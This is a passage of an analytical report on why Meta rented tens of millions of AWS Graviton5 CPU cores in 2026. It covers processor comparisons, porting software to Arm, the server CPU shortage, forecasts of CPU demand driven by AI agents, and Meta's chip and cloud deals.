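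An Intel virtual CPU is usually only half a core, so if Phoronix compared instances with equal numbers of virtual CPUs, Graviton had twice as many physical cores. That comparison is fair to a customer who pays by the virtual CPU, but Graviton's lead doesn't show that a Graviton5 core is faster than an Intel one. Intel's largest Granite Rapids chip has 128 cores. Its planned successor, Diamond Rapids, has 256, but Wong and Patel expect the main version to have 192 working cores, with one thread each, and to be only about 40% faster.

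| Processor | Cores | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton5 | 192 | 845 GB/s | 4.4 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 192 | 614 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 1,640 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | about 800 GB/s | about 6 GB/s |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1,200 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |

AMD's newer Venice generation beats Graviton5 on almost every specification. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* lists the top model with up to 1,024 MB of shared cache, more than five times Graviton5's, and clock speeds above 5 GHz.

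Nvidia's Vera has fewer cores than Graviton5 but far more memory bandwidth for each. Nvidia designed the core itself instead of using one of Arm's, and each runs two threads. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that a server with two Vera chips beat AMD and Intel servers in Phoronix's scientific computing tests. A result from the AI company Prime Intellect is more relevant to agents. According to Nvidia, which has an interest in publicising it, Prime Intellect found that Vera's memory stayed quick to respond as more workloads ran in parallel. Vera would suit sandboxes that process a lot of data, but Graviton5's additional cores are probably more useful for light ones that mostly wait.

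Graviton5 lacks results on agentic workloads, but Arm's AGI CPU, which shares its core design, has some. Arm says the AGI CPU is on average 20% faster per chip than AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755 across seven agentic workloads (Uko, 2026, *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*). The AGI CPU has 6% more cores, so its advantage per core is about 13%. Udinmwen (2026), in *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers*, reports that the AGI CPU started sandboxes up to 45% faster than the EPYC 9965.

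These results suggest that Graviton5's cores handle agents well, perhaps better than Phoronix's ranking implies. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the results, because Arm developed the test method for its own AGI CPU, with help from Fujitsu, OpenAI and Meta, the chip's first customer. Graviton5 also has 41% more cores than the AGI CPU sharing about the same memory bandwidth, so its cores may slow down more when all are busy.

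The other big difference is that Meta can buy processors from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Arm for its own data centres, while AWS offered Graviton5 only for rent.

### Moving software from x86 to Arm

A company that has a program's source code can often move the program to Graviton just by recompiling it. Programs in languages such as Python and Java need fewer changes because the software that runs them already has an Arm version, but many Python packages contain compiled parts that must also be replaced with Arm versions.

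Some code needs more work to run on Arm. Developers sometimes speed up a program by writing instructions for a particular processor by hand, and they have to rewrite these for Arm. Arm processors can also reorder reads and writes to memory in more ways than x86 processors can, which can expose bugs in programs with several threads. A company then has to test everything again, and if it keeps its x86 servers, it has to maintain two versions.

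Several AWS customers report an easy move, but most of them were already using Arm, so their experience is weaker evidence about switching to it. Of these, ClickHouse, a database company, needed no code changes to go from Graviton3 to Graviton4 and then to test Graviton5, and KBR only recompiled its software. HubSpot is better evidence because it began moving most of its work to Graviton in 2023, and it cut costs by 15% to 20% at similar performance. Atlassian has moved more than 3,000 instances.

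Large technology companies have an advantage here because they control most of their own software. Wong and Patel contrast them with ordinary businesses, which moved to Arm so slowly that Ampere's Altra, an earlier Arm server chip, arrived before most software was ready for it.

Unlike a company's own services, a coding agent may need to build whatever project a user gives it, including one that depends on a library available only for x86. Emulation software can translate x86 instructions as the program runs, but that slows the program down. Meta could send such tasks to x86 servers and keep the rest on Graviton.

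Little is public about Meta's own experience with Graviton beyond Bshara's remark that the company had used it on a small scale. Meta's collaboration with Arm on the AGI CPU suggests that it was preparing to run a good deal of software on Arm anyway. If so, adapting its programs would serve both chips, and the Graviton deal would require less extra work than it would for a company new to Arm.

### Is it energy-efficient?

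Amazon's announcement of the Meta deal credits Graviton5 with "leading energy efficiency", and AWS calls it the most energy-efficient processor it has ever built, but neither claim comes with a figure. The only number in that passage of the announcement is a 25% gain in performance, and efficiency also depends on how much power the chip uses. If each core does 25% more work but also draws 25% more power, its efficiency hasn't changed.

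Amazon's explanation is plausible. A 3-nanometre process generally needs less energy for the same calculation than an older one. Amazon also uses bare-die cooling, in which the cooler touches the silicon directly, with no metal lid between them, and it designs the chip and the server together. Graviton3's low power use also supports the explanation. However, customers who rent a Graviton5 server can time their programs but can't see how much electricity the server uses.

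Arm's results for the AGI CPU offer some indirect support. Arm calculates that a rack of its chips would do nearly twice as much agent work as a rack of EPYC 9755s. Each chip is only 20% faster, so most of that advantage comes from fitting about 1.6 times as many chips into the rack. However, Arm modelled the racks instead of measuring them, and Amazon's servers have a different design.

"Leading" is harder to justify than "efficient". AMD's EPYC 9965 also uses a 3-nanometre process, and AMD says its Venice chip, which uses a newer process, does more than 1.7 times as much work per watt. Graviton5 can't be ranked against either chip unless Amazon publishes its power consumption on the same test.

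## Were server processors scarce in 2026, and will agents keep them so?

Server CPUs were scarce throughout 2026. Many buyers waited two or three months, and the six-month wait quoted in coverage of the Meta deal was close to the worst case. Prices kept rising, and Intel still couldn't meet demand in October. Agents will probably keep demand growing, but the best-known forecasts of that growth come from Intel and Arm, which both profit when companies buy more CPUs. The shortage also had causes unrelated to agents, such as Intel's manufacturing problems.

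### How long did buyers have to wait?

Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure* put the wait for a server CPU at roughly six months, up from about two weeks before agents increased demand. The six-month figure comes from a Reuters report of 6 February, republished by RTÉ as *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*. Intel had warned customers in China that deliveries could take *up to* six months. The longest delays were for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, which were no longer its newest chips. AMD's customers faced waits of 8 to 10 weeks for some products.

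The two-week figure probably comes from Nikkei Asia. According to DIGITIMES and PC Gamer, Nikkei reported that waits for both PC and server processors had grown from one or two weeks to 8 to 12 weeks, and to six months in extreme cases.

Waits seem to have lengthened later in the year. Fusion Worldwide's *Server CPU Shortage 2026* gives waits of 8 to 22 weeks domestically and six to eight months in parts of Asia, but Fusion is a parts broker and benefits when buyers worry about supply. Customers' contracts are better evidence. In *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*, James (2026) reported in July that the deals guaranteed purchase volumes for about a year without fixing prices. A customer would accept such terms only if it worried more about getting the chips than about their price.

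### How much did prices rise?

The widely quoted 10% to 20% rise in server processor prices since March comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited manufacturers that build computers for other brands. TrendForce (2026) relayed the figure on 22 April, so it covers less than two months. PC processor prices rose by 5% to 10% over the same period.

Other reports cover different sellers and dates. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel had already raised prices twice and planned a third increase in May that would take them about 30% above 2025 levels. AMD planned two server-chip increases totalling 16% to 17%, according to TechSpot's *CPU prices jump 20% since March*. By July, James was reporting a rise of more than 40% alongside the Chinese deals. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

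Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said in April that Intel had raised prices to cover some of its higher costs, but that selling more chips would add more to revenue than the higher prices would, according to the transcript *$INTC Intel Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Newer chips also have more cores and cost more each, so the average price of a server CPU can rise even if the price per core doesn't.

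### Why was there a shortage?

An analyst asked whether Intel's revenue would be 10% higher if it could make enough chips. Zinsner gave no number but said the unmet demand "starts with a B", meaning billions of dollars. Intel expected revenue of about $14.3 billion that quarter, so 10% would have been about $1.4 billion. Tom's Hardware reported the remark as being about Xeon chips, but the transcript shows it was about the whole company. Some of the unmet demand was for PC chips, though Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said demand was running ahead of supply especially for Xeons.

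According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at a conference in March that AMD's customers had described demand as "perhaps… under-forecasted". This was not an admission that AMD itself had under-forecast demand, but Su also said that demand for CPUs had "far exceeded my expectations", so AMD had evidently misjudged it too.

Other server parts were scarce too. Servers need power-management chips, which supply each component with the right voltage, and baseboard management controllers, which let operators monitor and restart a machine remotely. Tom's Hardware put the wait for these at 35 to 40 weeks, longer than for most CPUs. It also cited a report in The Register that TrendForce had cut its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13% because of the shortages. Chip manufacturers preferred to make AI chips, which were more profitable.

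In February, Reuters listed agents as only one of several causes of the shortage. Intel was struggling with its manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. TSMC, which makes AMD's chips, was prioritizing AI chips. Memory prices were also rising, so some Chinese customers bought CPUs early so they could buy the memory for the same servers before prices rose further.

Supply grew, but not fast enough to meet demand. The market researcher IDC put worldwide server revenue at $122.6 billion in the first quarter, including $68.9 billion from GPU servers (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter*). In the second quarter, total revenue was $166.3 billion, including $87.4 billion from GPU servers (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Revenue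 from all other servers therefore rose 47%, from $53.7 billion to $78.9 billion. Higher prices account for part of that increase, and some of those servers may contain accelerators other than GPUs, but IDC found that shipments were also rising.

### Who wanted all of Amazon's Graviton capacity?

The shortage also affected companies that rent their processors. In his annual letter to Amazon shareholders, Andy Jassy wrote that two large AWS customers had asked to buy all of the company's Graviton capacity for 2026. Amazon refused because other customers needed it too.

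Jassy didn't name the two customers, and neither does Constellation Research's *Meta gobbles up AWS Graviton capacity*, which quotes his remark, so it isn't known whether Meta was one of them. Amazon still agreed to supply Meta with tens of millions of cores, so it either had spare cores or expected to add more.

The requests are good evidence that large companies feared running out of CPUs, but weaker evidence of how many they needed. A customer might ask for everything to improve its chances of getting a large share. Counting both requests as real demand would also make demand look twice as large as Amazon's entire capacity, even without including other customers.

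### Had the shortage eased by late 2026?

The shortage had not eased at Intel. In April the company expected its supply to improve every quarter, but on 29 October its chief executive, Tan, said he was "disappointed" that it hadn't met demand. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, reports three reasons. Intel was still working on the yield and speed of one of its manufacturing processes, and the industry was short of substrates, the boards that hold chips inside a package. An explosion had also killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel, and the resulting shutdown would reduce shipments of older server CPUs.

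AMD was doing much better. Its server sales to both cloud providers and other businesses more than doubled in the third quarter; it had forecast growth above 80% (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). When an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, CEO Lisa Su said AMD was working with suppliers to increase output, but didn't say how far supply fell short.

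An executive at a US company that builds systems with Intel chips told Martin that he hadn't seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had secured enough chips for ordinary business customers, while the largest cloud companies tell suppliers, "I'll take everything you have".

### Will there be one CPU for every GPU?

On the April call, Tan said the ratio of CPUs to GPUs used to be one to eight, was now one to four, and was moving "towards parity or even better". Tom's Hardware attributes these figures to Zinsner, but Zinsner gave different figures, broken down by type of work. He said training uses seven or eight GPUs per CPU, running models uses three or four, and agents use about one or perhaps fewer.

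Zinsner's version is more useful because it shows what would have to change for the overall ratio to reach 1:1. Suppose a company uses 30% of its GPUs for training, 50% for ordinary queries and 20% for agents. For every 100 GPUs, it would need about 4 CPUs for training, 14 for queries and 20 for agents. That is 38 CPUs in total, or one for every 2.6 GPUs, with agents using just over half of the CPUs. The company would need one CPU per GPU overall only if nearly all of its GPUs ran agents, or if agents needed more than one CPU per GPU.

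Intel didn't say where its ratios came from, or whether they describe all the chips in use or only new purchases. The ratios also don't account for the number of cores on each chip. One 64-core CPU per GPU provides as many cores as one 256-core CPU for every four GPUs. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, expects CPUs with 256 and even 512 cores, according to TrendForce, so a data centre could quadruple its CPU cores without changing its ratio of CPUs to GPUs.

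### Arm's 120 million cores per gigawatt

Arm's forecast avoids that problem by counting cores. At the launch of the AGI CPU in March, Haas said a one-gigawatt AI data centre has about 30 million CPU cores, and that agents would raise this to at least 120 million. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) estimates that such a data centre has 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. At 550,000, there would be about 55 cores per accelerator today and at least 220 or so with agents.

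The two companies disagree about the current ratio of CPUs to accelerators. The Next Platform assumes about 100 cores per CPU, so 30 million cores would mean 300,000 CPUs, or roughly one for every two accelerators. Matching Intel's 1:4 ratio would require an average of about 220 cores per CPU, more than a Graviton5 has.

Haas mainly argued that agents send queries to models at more than 15 times the rate of people using chatbots. But extra queries also need extra accelerators, so the number of cores per gigawatt rises only if each query leads to more CPU work, as when an agent runs tests or searches a database. Haas didn't explain how he got from 15 times the queries to four times the cores. According to Arm, he later told investors that the fourfold increase might be too low.

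Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calculates in *Arm's $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* (2026) that 120 million cores in Arm's own racks would use most of a one-gigawatt data centre's electricity. At 8,160 cores and 36 kilowatts per rack, they would need about 14,700 racks and 530 megawatts, leaving less than half of the gigawatt for accelerators. Haas may have meant that the CPUs would be in addition to a gigawatt of accelerators, but then the site would need considerably more than a gigawatt.

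Burke suggests that Arm's figure may reflect the unusual needs of Meta's recommendation systems, which choose what users see. Burke still expects much higher demand for CPUs, and Futurum's forecast of about one CPU per GPU is close to Intel's. Futurum works for technology companies, so it isn't entirely independent either. The executive who spoke to Martin said his business customers weren't yet building data centres for the kind of agents that would need one CPU per GPU.

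Converting everything to cores makes it easier to compare the forecasts with real systems. The Intel figures below assume 128-core CPUs.

| Forecast or system | CPU cores per accelerator |
|---|---|
| Amazon's experiments in training coding agents | 16 (virtual CPUs, for sandboxes only) |
| Intel's ratio for today, 1:4 | 32 |
| Arm's estimate for today | about 55 |
| Intel's possible future ratio, 1:1 | 128 |
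| Arm's estimate with agents | about 220 |
| The cluster described in *SwarmX* | 1,000 or more |

The *SwarmX* cluster already exceeds Arm's forecast, but the measured workloads suggest a lower number. If a coding agent uses 22% of a core and the operator aims for 50% utilisation, 220 cores could serve 500 agents at once. One accelerator would have to run the model for all 500. That may be possible with a small model, but the stored conversations for the 70-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier could alone take more than 5 terabytes, far more memory than any accelerator has.

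Intel and Arm both have an interest in high forecasts. Intel sells server CPUs, and Arm earns royalties on chips that use its designs, including Graviton. Haas gave his estimate at the launch of Arm's own server CPU, which the company hopes will earn $15 billion a year by 2031. The forecasts may still be right, but they are better read as sales projections.

### What would Arm's figures mean for Meta?

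Forty million cores would be enough for about a third of a gigawatt of AI computing if agents need as many cores as Arm predicts, or for 1.3 gigawatts at today's ratio of cores to power. But Arm's figure for today includes host CPUs, which Meta's rented cores can't replace. It may be fairer to compare the forty million cores with the extra 90 million per gigawatt that Arm expects agents to add.

| Cores per gigawatt | 20 million rented | 40 million rented | 90 million rented |
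|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (today) | 0.67 GW | 1.33 GW | 3.0 GW |
| 90 million (added for agents) | 0.22 GW | 0.44 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 120 million (total with agents) | 0.17 GW | 0.33 GW | 0.75 GW |

If Arm's forecast is right, the deal is small compared with Meta's plans. The six gigawatts of AMD GPUs that Meta agreed to in February would need 720 million cores if they all ran agents, 18 times as many as Meta would be renting. Even at today's ratio, they would need 180 million. Meta also has other CPUs, including millions of AMD server chips it had installed by October, according to Lilly.

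### What could end the shortage?

Operators could make better use of the cores they have by overcommitting them, as DeepSeek does, and this becomes more attractive as CPUs become more expensive. Demand may also grow more slowly if most agents use only tools that need little CPU time.

New chips will add less supply than the number of announcements suggests, because a new design helps only if a factory has room to make it. AMD began shipping Venice in the third quarter, Arm planned to start producing the AGI CPU by the end of the year, and Nvidia now sells Vera separately from its GPUs. But TechSpot reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia are competing for TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines to make their new CPUs, and Graviton5 also uses 3-nanometre technology. Venice uses a newer process, which should reduce some of that competition.

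Intel can expand its own factories. It raised $20 billion by selling shares in August and plans to spend much more on manufacturing and components over the next several quarters, according to Martin. Falling PC sales may also free some capacity for servers. Intel expected its PC revenue to drop 20% in the fourth quarter, and AMD was planning for the number of PCs sold to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

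Demand could also turn out to be smaller than the orders placed. During a shortage, companies often order early or ask several suppliers for the same parts, then cut back once deliveries improve. Chip buyers did this during the pandemic, and many cut their orders in 2022 and 2023 while they used up their stocks. The early CPU purchases in China and the two requests for all of Amazon's Graviton capacity look similar, although nobody has measured how common such ordering was in 2026.

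Long contracts make a sudden collapse in orders less likely. Zinsner said most of Intel's contracts last three to five years and set both volumes and prices. But customers may commit to more chips than they turn out to need, and those that do may buy few others for years.

Most forecasts expect the server processor market to stay tight in 2027. Commercial Times expects shortages to last through the year, and AMD thinks its server CPU revenue could double, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). After 2027, scarcity largely depends on whether businesses start using agents as heavily as Intel and Arm predict. The systems builder's customers had not done so by October.

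## Why does Meta rent these processors when it buys and designs so many chips?

Most of the chips Meta buys or designs are accelerators, which can't take over a CPU's work. The alternatives to Graviton were CPUs from AMD, Nvidia, Arm or Intel, and Meta buys from at least the first three. Meta was short of capacity in 2026, and it probably rented from Amazon as well to get working servers sooner than it could add its own. Its official reason, diversification, is true but would apply to almost any new supplier, and nobody outside the two companies can check whether Graviton was cheap. By October, Meta was running at least part of its new personal agent on AMD processors, so its agents don't depend on Graviton alone.

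### Which agents does Meta run?

Early coverage of the deal treated Meta as the maker of Llama, a family of models that developers could download and run themselves, and Network World called it "the Llama builder". But earlier in April, Meta had launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse Spark powers the company's chatbot, according to *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026). In July, Meta released an improved version, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described as strong at coding, using tools and operating a computer. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder, released in October, "our first frontier model", meaning one that competes with the most capable models.

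The product most relevant to CPUs is a personal agent, also called Muse, that Meta launched in September. It operates websites, handles email, books trips and keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for confirmation before sending an email or making a payment. *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up after about six weeks, and about a quarter of them used it daily.

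Meta wouldn't need tens of millions of cores to serve that many users if it shared the cores efficiently. Suppose each of the 2.5 million daily users has an agent that uses half a core for an hour a day. At 50% utilisation, Meta would need about 104,000 cores. It would need far more if it reserved a core for each of the 10 million people who had set up Muse, even when they weren't using it, but 790,000 would be enough if it packed their sandboxes as tightly as DeepSeek does.

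Meta announced the Graviton deal about five months before it launched Muse, so it was probably planning for many more users. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said it was "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years. A billion sandboxes at DeepSeek's density would need about 79 million cores. However, a three-year contract would end before then.

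The cost of computing is one reason Meta hasn't launched Muse worldwide. Zuckerberg expects the agent to become highly profitable within a few years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Meta plans to cut the computing cost of each unit of service by more than 90% within a year by using idle capacity, choosing more efficient models and running them more efficiently. Most of these savings seem to come from the model. A cheaper model doesn't reduce the work of loading a website or searching a mailbox, so a worldwide launch could increase Meta's need for CPUs even as GPU costs per user fell.

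Meta's other agents probably need less CPU time per conversation. By July, more than a million businesses a week were using its business agents to answer customers or complete sales on WhatsApp and Messenger. An agent used by Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, takes customers from choosing a car to paying for it, and handled 85% of conversations without human help. This kind of work mostly involves looking up records and sending messages. Meta also has agents that test changes to its recommendation systems, and these could need much more CPU time. Selling access to Muse Spark should add little CPU work, because outside developers can run their agents' tools on their own machines.

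### What else does Meta buy, rent or design?

The table lists Meta's main chip and cloud agreements. The dollar figures come from The Next Web, not from company filings.

| Date | Supplier | What Meta gets | Reported value | How Meta gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Nvidia | Millions of GPUs, standalone Grace and Vera CPUs, networking | About $50 billion | Buys |
| February 2026 | AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs | About $60 billion | Buys |
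| First half of 2026 | Google | AI accelerators | Not disclosed | Buys, according to Deutscher |
| March 2026 | Arm | AGI CPU | Not disclosed | Buys, after helping to develop it |
| March 2026 | Broadcom | Four new MTIA accelerators, under an agreement that runs to 2029 | Not disclosed | Designs in-house with Broadcom |
| By April 2026 | CoreWeave | AI cloud capacity until December 2032 | $35 billion | Rents |
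| By April 2026 | Nebius | AI infrastructure | $27 billion | Rents |
| April 2026 | AWS | Tens of millions of Graviton cores | "Billions" | Rents |

The reported values are rough. Press estimates of the AMD agreement range from $60 billion to $100 billion. AMD said in a statement in 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026) that the plan is for *up to* six gigawatts, so these estimates may assume that Meta takes the full amount. The Next Web puts Meta's total commitments above $200 billion, but the four deals it gives figures for add up to $172 billion, so Broadcom and Amazon would have to account for the rest.

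Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, but Meta has not published a breakdown. Dolphin Research's *Meta (Trans)* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes the increase to multi-year contracts for cloud services and infrastructure. By The Next Web's figures, the Nvidia and AMD deals from that quarter would total $110 billion on their own, so some of that $110 billion was probably optional or not yet committed. The quarter ended on 31 March, so the increase may not include the Graviton contract.

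Only Nvidia, AMD, Arm and AWS supply Meta with CPUs. MTIA, Meta's own design, is an accelerator. Meta can now release a new version every six months or less, according to The Next Web, but new versions don't help Meta run compilers or databases. The many accelerators on the list strengthen the case for renting CPUs, because a company that runs more models for agents also needs more computing for the agents' tools.

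### Did the October deals make Graviton less important?

On 27 October, Meta announced that Nvidia would buy $3 billion of its shares and AMD $1 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*). Broadcom is also taking part, probably with another $1 billion. The purchases are a small part of a share sale that could raise $97.5 billion, Meta's first public issue of new shares since 2013. Meta planned to raise $37.5 billion immediately and up to $60 billion more from early 2027.

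AMD and Nvidia are therefore providing a small amount of financing to a customer that buys their chips. AMD's $1 billion is less than 2% of even the lower estimate of its sales to Meta. The February agreement also includes performance-based warrants that could give Meta roughly 10% of AMD's shares, according to The Next Web.

The "millions" of EPYC CPUs in Lilly's headline about the investment are the total that Meta has installed over several generations, not a new order, and AMD had already said "millions" in July. Still, Meta has far more AMD cores than the Graviton deal is likely to provide. If it has two million EPYC chips averaging 64 cores each, it has 128 million AMD cores, more than three times the 40 million assumed for Graviton.

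AMD said its EPYC processors already support the dedicated computing environments behind the Muse agent (杨, 2026, *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*). This sounds like the sandbox work that Graviton seemed intended for. No comparable statement that Muse runs on Graviton had come to light by early December.

Meta's AMD servers could handle steady demand and programs that need x86, while Graviton handles growth. In July, Meta was still testing AMD's newer Venice processors in its labs and preparing to deploy them at scale. Graviton is a useful addition until those processors arrive in large numbers.

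Nvidia's CPUs may compete with Graviton for the same work. Meta has standalone Nvidia CPUs that could run agents, and it plans to explore working with Nvidia on OpenShell, a toolkit for running agents in isolated sandboxes. Meta also plans to use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, which companies often install together in racks of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The CPUs in those racks host the GPUs, so they don't replace rented CPUs.

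The October announcements therefore make an expansion of the Graviton deal less likely than it looked in April, but they don't undermine the first deployment. Meta has reportedly committed to at least three years. Meta will have more alternatives when it decides whether to use the contract's "flexibility to expand".

### What does Meta gain and lose by renting?

The biggest practical difference is that rented CPUs come with a building and a power supply. Meta was trying to nearly double its total capacity in 2026 and was building four GPU clusters of more than a gigawatt each. Hyperion, its flagship campus in Louisiana, is to use 5 gigawatts but was still under construction. Renting 40 million cores, which need roughly 90 to 175 megawatts, would leave that much power for GPUs in Meta's own buildings.

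Renting also suits Meta's capacity plans. Susan Li, its finance chief, said in July that the company wanted as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it was securing land and power but waiting to decide on servers until it knew what it needed. A rental that begins in 2026 adds computing in the years when Meta is shortest of it, though a contract for three years or more limits its flexibility after that.

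Renting servers also appears differently in Meta's accounts than buying them. When Meta buys a server, the price counts as capital expenditure at once, and Meta then depreciates the cost over the server's life. Rent normally counts as an operating expense while Meta uses the server. This matters to investors who watch Meta's capital expenditure closely, and Meta raised its forecast of that spending for 2026 three times during the year.

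| Date of guidance | Capital expenditure expected in 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | $115–135 billion |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion |

The April increase came five days after the Graviton announcement. Meta (2026) attributed it mainly to higher component prices, and Dolphin Research mentions memory in particular. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first three quarters, so it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth to reach even the bottom of its October range. Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure, fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.8 billion in the second. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it was negative $2.1 billion in the third.

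Renting doesn't relieve much of that pressure. If comparable servers cost $30,000 per CPU (an illustrative figure), 208,000 CPUs would cost about $6.2 billion, or between 4% and 5% of Meta's expected capital expenditure for the year. Meta could have afforded that in April, when it had $81 billion in cash and securities. Rent also reduces free cash flow, but more gradually. Some of the rent might even count as capital expenditure, because Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in that figure. Neither company has disclosed how Meta accounts for the contract.

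The main cost of renting is the supplier's profit. At the earlier estimate of $10 billion for 40 million cores, Meta would pay $48,000 per chip over three years, or $16,000 a year. Suppose it could buy equivalent hardware for $30,000 and run it for $2,000 a year. Owning it would cost $36,000 over three years, so renting would be a third more expensive even if the hardware were worthless afterwards. If Meta kept it for six years, the cost would fall to $7,000 a year, less than half the rent. The real gap could be smaller because Amazon designs its own chip and doesn't pay another chipmaker's margin.

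Renting also makes Meta more dependent on Amazon, which The Next Web points out is a competitor in advertising, commerce and AI. It fits oddly with the approach Zuckerberg described to investors in July. He said Meta was "a full stack technology company" that builds its own data centres, chips and basic software, and argued that it should also control its own models.

Meta can tolerate depending on Amazon because it could run much of the same Arm software on Nvidia's CPUs or Arm's own, though it would also have to move its agents' files and databases. The contract presumably guarantees supply until it ends, but after that Amazon could ask for a higher price or give other customers priority.

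### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The most convincing explanation is that Meta was short of capacity and could get it sooner by renting. On the July call, Li said Meta was "supply constrained" (she said "demand", which Meta corrected in the transcript) and expected to remain so, even in its core business. She also said near-term capacity was more valuable than later capacity. Among the newest alternatives to Graviton5, Venice was still in Meta's laboratories, and Arm didn't expect to begin producing the AGI CPU until the end of the year.

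The shortage of finished data centres explains a three-year contract better than the shortage of CPUs does, since data centres take far longer to build and the wait for AMD processors was only 8 to 10 weeks. That wait was inconvenient, but Meta had plenty of other options, according to Bshara. Without a published delivery schedule, nobody outside the companies can check how much time Meta saved by renting.

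Meta's diversification policy predates this deal. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet its growing needs "both by building our own infrastructure and contracting with third party cloud providers". In its Graviton announcement, Meta says that no single chip architecture can serve every workload efficiently. That explains why Meta needs CPUs as well as accelerators, but not why it needs a fourth CPU supplier.

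A fourth supplier protects Meta if another one delivers late, raises its prices or produces a disappointing chip. It offers less protection against manufacturing problems, because TSMC makes both Graviton5 and AMD's processors, and Meta would have trouble getting either if TSMC stopped production.

Price performance, the reason Bshara gave, is the hardest explanation to test because the price is secret. Matt Kimball of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy gave Network World a similar explanation, calling Graviton5 a "cost- and efficiency-optimized general-purpose compute layer" and pointing out that small savings on each task add up at Meta's scale. That's true, but it would apply equally to a cheap AMD server. Even a large discount on Amazon's list price wouldn't show that renting cost less than buying.

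Kimball is more persuasive when he calls the deal "most definitely additive", meaning that Meta was building around its accelerators rather than replacing them. The events of October support him. He also says the deal is about control of the AI system as well as scale. A guaranteed supply does give Meta more control over its plans, but renting seems a strange way to get control, since Amazon owns the servers.

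Nabeel Sherif of Info-Tech Research Group, also speaking to Network World, expected Meta to use the capacity mainly for its own experiments and products. He thought it could also prepare the company to sell AI services, perhaps by offering Llama to developers. Within three months, Meta began selling access to a different model, Muse Spark.

### Why rent computing while planning to sell it?

On 1 July, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta planned to sell its spare computing capacity. Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius fell 13.9% and 17%, according to Deutscher. Both companies rent computing to Meta, and investors feared that it would spend less with them and also become a competitor, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). Meta was still developing the plans and considering whether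 to sell raw computing or access to models it hosted for customers.

Eight days later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea and said an AI cloud business "makes sense" (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). In April, Kimball had thought Meta was unlikely to compete with the big cloud companies as a general-purpose provider. He may still be right, because selling spare AI capacity is a much narrower business than AWS.

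Anthropic could become the first customer. On 17 July, the New York Times reported that it was discussing a two-year, $10 billion lease of Meta's data-centre capacity. Anthropic had suggested the idea in June and wanted the option to cancel early. The talks were at an early stage and could fail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). The report didn't identify the hardware, but SiliconANGLE thought Nvidia chips more likely than Meta's own because Anthropic's software already runs on Nvidia's.

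If so, Meta would be renting out GPUs while renting CPUs from Amazon, which is consistent because the two do different work. The trade could even be profitable, since Anthropic would pay Meta about $5 billion a year, and the Graviton cores would cost Meta about $3.3 billion a year if the contract is worth $10 billion over three years.

But Meta also rents GPUs, from CoreWeave and Nebius, so the difference between the two kinds of chip doesn't fully explain why it rents. On the July call, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Meta was renting to fill temporary gaps or to match different chips to different work. Zuckerberg replied that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", so Meta was getting many offers for its capacity and also had valuable uses for it.

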